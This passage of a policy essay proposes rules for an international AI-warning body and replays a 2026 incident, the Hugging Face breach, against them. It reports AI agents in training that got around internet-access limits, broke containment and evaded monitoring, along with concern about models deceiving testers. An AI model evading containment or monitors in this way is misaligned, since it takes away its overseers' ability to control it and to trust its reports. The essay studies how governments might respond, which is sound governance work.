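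Inspection is probably most promising for checking whether a company took ordinary care, because nobody has to interpret a model's behaviour. An inspector can, for example, check whether agents in a hacking test had a route to the internet. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Inspectors who visited several companies could test that claim and supply the evidence missing from the dispute over negligence.

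Even after such visits, governments would not know what the models of 2028 will do, and much of the disagreement about loss of control is about that. Nuclear inspectors face the same limit. Grossi has warned that Iran's stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has one. He can estimate what the material would allow, but not what Iran's leaders will decide. Estimating what a future AI model could do is harder, because the model has not been built.

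Repeated inspection could still narrow the disagreement. Evaluators could run comparable tests on each new generation of models and measure whether concealment rises or falls as ability increases. A rise would support forecasts of trouble, while a fall would support the people who expect better engineering to solve the problem. The tests would have to cover several generations of models, and evaluators would need steady access to all of them, including some that companies never release.

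## Rules that would help an AI body act in time

Evaluators working inside AI developers could supply better evidence about AI agents. Governments would still need someone to hand over that evidence, someone to issue a warning, and a way to act before everyone agrees. Seven rules could help, and each has a precedent in another field.

| Rule | Precedent | Reason for inaction it answers |
|---|---|---|
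| Protected reports of precursor signals | NASA's scheme for aviation near misses | The people who know first keep quiet |
| A graded alarm raised by experts | The EU's scientific panel on AI | States would rather not hear, and experts can only answer yes or no |
| Thresholds with a default action | Stock-market circuit breakers | Nobody wants to act first |
| Deadlines | EU merger control | Delay costs officials nothing |
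| Majority voting, or adoption unless all object | World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings | One state can block a decision |
| Provisional measures that expire | The WTO's food-safety agreement | Governments fear being stuck with a bad rule |
| Published dissent | The Bank of England's votes on interest rates | Consensus weakens a warning |

### Protected reports of precursor signals

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The US aviation regulator soon set up a scheme for reporting near misses and had NASA run it, because pilots distrusted an office that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an honest mistake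 within ten days usually escapes a penalty, and NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons.

An AI body could copy most of this. A developer that caught agents deceiving testers, evading network limits or altering records would have to tell its government and the AI body within, say, 72 hours, even if the agents had damaged nothing. Governments would also have to pass on whatever they learned by other means. Staff could report directly, without their employer's permission.

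Parts of such a system already exist. The EU has opened a confidential whistleblower tool for breaches of its AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But neither sends reports to an international body.

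David Robinson, who led transparency work in OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October and published his concerns in *The Atlantic*. 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ* relays his account of a model in training that got around limits on its internet access after OpenAI had tightened its controls. The monitoring system should have stopped the run automatically but only alerted staff. Other developers could learn from this kind of early warning, and an employee should be able to report it without resigning.

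The main difficulty is sorting the reports. NASA receives about 100,000 a year, and an AI body with a small staff could easily overlook an important one. Leniency could also protect careless companies, so it should cover only prompt and complete reports.

### Experts who can raise a graded alarm

WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency without any state's consent. The closest equivalent for AI is a panel of 60 experts that the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under the panel's founding regulation (EUR-Lex), members should be independent of every AI provider. The UN Panel, by contrast, includes a Google DeepMind executive.

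The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the experts to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. They have to give the facts and their reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of all members must agree, so an alert needs 31 votes. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 members take part, more than two-thirds of them must be in favour.

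"Reason to suspect" is a suitably low standard for a contested warning, and no government has a vote. What follows is much less certain, because the Commission "may" then use its powers but does not have to:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary and with help from independent experts.
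3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 90 does not set a deadline for the Commission to respond to an alert or require it to explain why it ignored one.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a European small-business group complaining that Europe's response until then had been "silence". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI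 Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, which must be wrong if Borak's report is correctly dated. According to Mondaq, most of the companies received questions about copyright and training data, while a separate set covered safety and security.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the two companies had to list every case in which a model broke containment and say what they had changed as a result. By the end of November there seemed to be no public record of a qualified alert, so the Commission evidently did not need one to ask questions. An alert would matter more if officials were reluctant to act, but then the word "may" would let them do nothing.

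An international office could keep the EU's low standard of suspicion and add a duty for states to answer in public. It should also have more than one level of alarm. A "notice" might call for sharing reports, a "warning" for outside evaluation and a meeting of states, and an "emergency" for temporary restrictions. In the earlier example, sharing reports was worthwhile at a 1% probability of harm, and halting training was worthwhile at 22%. The office could ask each expert for a probability, publish the median and the range, and set the level of alarm accordingly. Unlike a majority vote, this method could raise an alarm over a danger that no expert thought more likely than not.

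Lower alert levels may falsely reassure people, as WHO's Ebola alarm may have done in 2026. States that dislike the office could also cut its budget.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Trading on US stock markets stops for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and until the next day at 20%. Officials don't have to decide whether the panic is justified, and nobody takes the blame for stopping the market. The rule paused trading four times in March 2020. A similar rule failed in China in January 2016. It paused trading at 5% and stopped it for the day at 7%, and it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the limit, and regulators dropped the rule that week.

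Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a similar limit for AI in November 2026, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* quotes him as saying that developers should not cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

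perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

N is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in a test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4.

Perplexity is a useful early signal because developers can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model. But the result depends on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens, so the companies would need a common test. Perplexity also shows little about how a model will behave once its developer has trained it to act as an agent. Developers therefore also need a behavioural trigger. For example, if agents cross a network boundary, the run would stop automatically and outside evaluators would come in.

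A known threshold may also help rivals trust one another. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which people had to pay together to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate. With an agreed limit, each state knows when the others have promised to act, though the limit cannot show where the real danger begins.

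States must also be able to carry out the default action. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before they have the will to use it. Barnett and Scher think a halt will eventually be necessary, which many people dispute. Someone who disagrees could still want the capacity as a precaution.

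A badly chosen threshold can encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent, as happened in China's stock market. Developers who expected a limit next year might rush to train their largest models this year.

### Deadlines

The IAEA's Board took 454 days to report its second finding against Iran because no rule set a date. EU merger law gives the Commission 25 working days to approve a proposed merger or open a full investigation. If it does neither, the companies may go ahead, so officials cannot reject a merger by ignoring it. An AI body would need the opposite default, in which the experts' proposed safeguard takes effect if states do not decide in time.

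People respond to deadlines by arguing about when the clock starts. Merging companies often negotiate informally for months before they file, and the Commission can stop the clock while it waits for information. Haste can also lead to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before US regulators' deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the regulators disputed the data. Short deadlines make sense for minor, reversible steps, and longer ones for a halt in training.

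### Adoption unless all object

Until 1995, governments adopted rulings in trade disputes by consensus, so the losing side could block them. The European Community blocked two rulings against its restrictions on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994. Since 1995, WTO members have had to adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

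The banana dispute soon came back under the new rule. Europe lost again and could not block the ruling, and in 1999 the United States won permission to retaliate against European trade worth $191 million a year. Two voting rules can rarely be compared this directly, though the comparison is imperfect because the United States had by then joined the complaint.

Automatic adoption still had a weak point, because one government could make it useless without repealing it by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. Three of the body's seven judges heard each appeal, and appointing a judge still required ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked new appointments. By 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. A losing government can now appeal to a body that cannot sit, and the other governments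 cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

An AI body should therefore apply the same voting rule to appointments and budgets as to decisions, and let experts stay in office until their successors arrive.

Letting a proposal pass unless every state objects would be a good rule for starting an investigation or calling a meeting. It is too strong for restrictions on training, because a single hostile state could push through a restriction against a rival. A two-thirds majority would be safer, and also requiring majorities within separate groups of states, as the ozone treaty does, would add protection. However, if one group were the states with leading AI developers, the United States and China would be its only members, so each would have a veto. Without that protection,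 either might refuse to join, and no voting formula fully solves this problem.

### Provisional measures that expire

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health offers one way to act on weak evidence. Normally a government must base an import restriction on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally on four conditions:

1. The scientific evidence is insufficient.
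2. The measure rests on the pertinent information available.
3. The government seeks the information needed for a better assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan failed the last two conditions in 1999. It required exporters to test treatments against a moth on each variety of fruit separately, and in about four years it had neither sought the right evidence nor reviewed the rule. In a later case about apples, the WTO's judges distinguished scientific uncertainty from insufficient evidence, so a government cannot use Article 5.7 merely because scientists disagree about a subject they have studied thoroughly. Experts on loss of control disagree partly because nobody has studied enough advanced agents, so the evidence would probably count as insufficient.

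Article 5.7 sets no fixed expiry date for provisional measures. In 2003 the EU provisionally banned five growth hormones in beef, and the ban was still in place more than 20 years later. An AI body's measures should lapse after 90 days unless members renew them based on new evidence.

An expiry date makes it easier to justify acting on a weak warning. In the earlier example, shortening a measure from four years to six months would lower the probability of harm needed to justify it from 8% to 1%, provided it still averted as much harm. But a measure can also expire while the danger continues. A developer that has the missing evidence could withhold it until the measure expires, so failure to cooperate should be a ground for renewal.

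### Published dissent

The Bank of England's nine-member interest rate committee publishes each member's vote by name, along with the reasons for disagreement. In 2004, the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found that these votes helped predict later rate changes. Disagreement among experts can therefore contain information that a single agreed statement would leave out.

Governments could also use published dissent about an AI warning to justify precautions. In 1998, in the first dispute over beef hormones, the WTO's judges accepted that a responsible government may base a measure on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. If eight of the UN Panel's 40 members had signed a stronger statement on the Hugging Face breach, a cautious government could have cited their reasons when asking developers for more safeguards.

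Too much openness can discourage dissent. After the US Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings, members disagreed aloud less often, according to the researchers Ellen Meade and David Stasavage. An AI body should therefore publish reasons but keep the debate private. Governments may also quote only the experts who suit them, but they can already pick out the reassuring sentences in a consensus text.

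### Three published proposals

Scholefield and colleagues have drafted a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test every model above it during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, states would have to make sure that development paused. These rules would apply to military as well as civilian models.

Other proposals would create a standing agency like the IAEA. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for example, propose a UN treaty under which an international organisation would monitor and enforce a limit on computing power.

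Isaak Mengesha, a researcher in Amsterdam, proposes a much more modest first step, a Scenario Response Registry. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file emergency plans before a crisis, setting out what they would do in given scenarios. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

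| Proposal | Trigger | Default | Who must join | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Institutes judge a risk unacceptable | States pause the model's development | The United States and China | A government may control the institute that judges its own companies |
| Agency with a computing limit (Miotti and Wasil) | Training exceeds the limit | The agency enforces the limit | UN member states | A low limit covers many harmless models |
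| Response registry (Mengesha) | A scenario the organisation has planned for | The organisation carries out its own plan | Any willing group | Organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out |

Miotti and Wasil's limit of 10²¹ operations is one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would work as an absolute safeguard only if governments accepted control over much ordinary research. The conditional treaty is better targeted, but its draft sets no date by which a pause must end and no deadline for the institutes' judgement.

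The registry is the easiest of the three to achieve because governments and companies could start it without a treaty. Mengesha calls binding global coordination unrealistic under present conditions and suggests starting within single countries or between allies. He concedes that filed plans could create false confidence, and that companies or officials could capture the process of choosing scenarios. A registry cannot make anyone act, but it could supply the default actions for a later agreement.

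### The 2026 incident replayed

If the rules had been in force in 2026, companies would have had 72 hours to report a precursor signal, and experts would have had seven days after the first report to choose a level of alarm. If the experts issued a warning, states would have had to meet within another seven days. Any safeguard the experts proposed would have taken effect 14 days after the warning unless two-thirds of members voted against it, and would have expired after 90 days.

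| Date in 2026 | Under these rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI reports any evasion its staff notice | Outsiders heard nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face reports the breach; experts issue a notice and ask Washington for facts | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 20–23 July | OpenAI reports its part; experts raise a warning and publish any dissent | OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents |
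| 30 July | States have met by this date | The Security Council met on 23 September |
| 6 August | A temporary rule on isolating agents in tests takes effect | No comparable international rule |
| 4 November | The rule ends unless members renew it on new evidence | The Paris Declaration followed five days later |

The formal warning would have come on 23 July, 60 days before the UN Panel's brief. A duty to report could have produced an earlier warning only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the evasion. After METR published its investigation on 26 August, members would also have had good evidence for deciding whether to renew the rule.

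A US refusal could have stopped the process at several points. OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies, and an international body cannot make them report unless US law supports it. The experts could still have issued their notice in July, because Hugging Face had made a public disclosure and OpenAI had acknowledged its part by the end of the month. Other states could also have met without the United States. But the temporary rule would not have bound OpenAI's work in the United States, so a US refusal would have mattered most on 6 August.

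China had little to refuse in July because no Chinese company was involved. Its absence would have mattered later, when American officials could object that the temporary rule restrained only American developers. If the breach had happened inside a Chinese laboratory and harmed no outsiders, a refusal by China would probably have kept the warning from reaching the experts.

The temporary rule might have helped. On 20 September, when the rule would still have been in force, another OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions in a training run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A rule requiring an automatic stop would have addressed the failure Robinson described, if OpenAI had implemented it properly.

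This replay benefits from hindsight, because someone who knows the outcome can easily choose deadlines that fit it. A real office would have received the Hugging Face report among many others and might have raised alarms that summer over incidents that have since been forgotten.

### Who should take part

| | Speed | Reach | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal body | Slow to create; could be quick afterwards if experts can act alone | Every member state, but powerful states may stay out or refuse to comply | Highest, since poorer countries have a vote |
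| Club of willing states | Could start within months | Its own companies, and foreign ones that want to sell there | Moderate; outsiders may see rules made by the rich |
| US-China channel | Potentially within hours | Nearly all the leading developers | Low; other countries only hear what the two pass on |

A universal body has the best claim to speak for people who would suffer from an AI accident but had no part in building the system. But the UN Panel, which governments agreed to create in September 2024, delivered its first report only in July 2026. Simon Chesterman, who took part in UN work on AI before that agreement, recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious (Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*). He also notes that human rights law grew partly because states sought wide participation and left deep obligations for later.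 An AI body could do the same by starting with reports.

A smaller group of countries could adopt stronger rules sooner. After the WTO's appeals system stopped working, the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other members set up their own in 2020, and Japan and Britain joined later. Their system cannot bind the United States, but it settles disputes among the countries that have joined.

A club with a large market can also affect companies outside it. The EU's rules apply to American developers that sell there, even though Washington did not agree to them. This influence is weaker over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, as OpenAI did in July. Regulating foreign companies can also provoke retaliation. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google in another field, Donald Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. *The EU AI Act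 Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said it would keep pursuing an international agreement despite American resistance and pointed to talks in the G7.

The bilateral channel would be the quickest way to warn the two states that can restrain most of the leading developers, but it is also the easiest to break off. Officials who learn about a dangerous model may see a chance to exploit a rival's weakness, and no third party would be there to object.

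A club of countries looks like the best place to start an expert office, because it doesn't need the consent of the United States or China. Those two could keep their own channel and send the office a short notice after each serious alert, without the technical details. If they refused, the office would have to rely on victims, whistleblowers and companies outside the two countries. The UN Panel could review the office's alarms and publish the reasons for any disagreement, so that countries outside the club could judge the alarms. But no club can impose a halt in training on the United States or China, so both would have to agree to one.

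### Whether change needs a crisis

Chesterman writes that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". States created the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, governments may not adopt strong rules until AI has done great harm.

The history is less discouraging than it sounds, because governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer before they knew about the ozone hole. A crisis also doesn't guarantee quick or binding action. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the Hugging Face breach produced mostly voluntary promises. Chesterman co-wrote the call to create an AI agency before a disaster happens, so he evidently does not see his historical claim as a reason to wait.

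The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 suggests that drafting rules in advance is a better way to prepare. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to report promptly any nuclear accident that might affect another country, and it took effect that October. They moved so quickly partly because they could work from voluntary guidelines on such reports, which the IAEA had published in 1985. Governments had been unwilling to make those guidelines binding before the accident.

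Governments that are not ready for a binding AI treaty can still agree on what counts as an incident, test a reporting channel and hold emergency exercises. Mengesha says a basic version of his registry would need little more than a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Scholefield and colleagues want incident reporting first because they expect that governments may act only after concrete harm. Governments that wait for a crisis to draft the rules may write hasty ones, like the US directive against Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the first crisis is an irreversible loss of control, they may have no time to negotiate afterwards.
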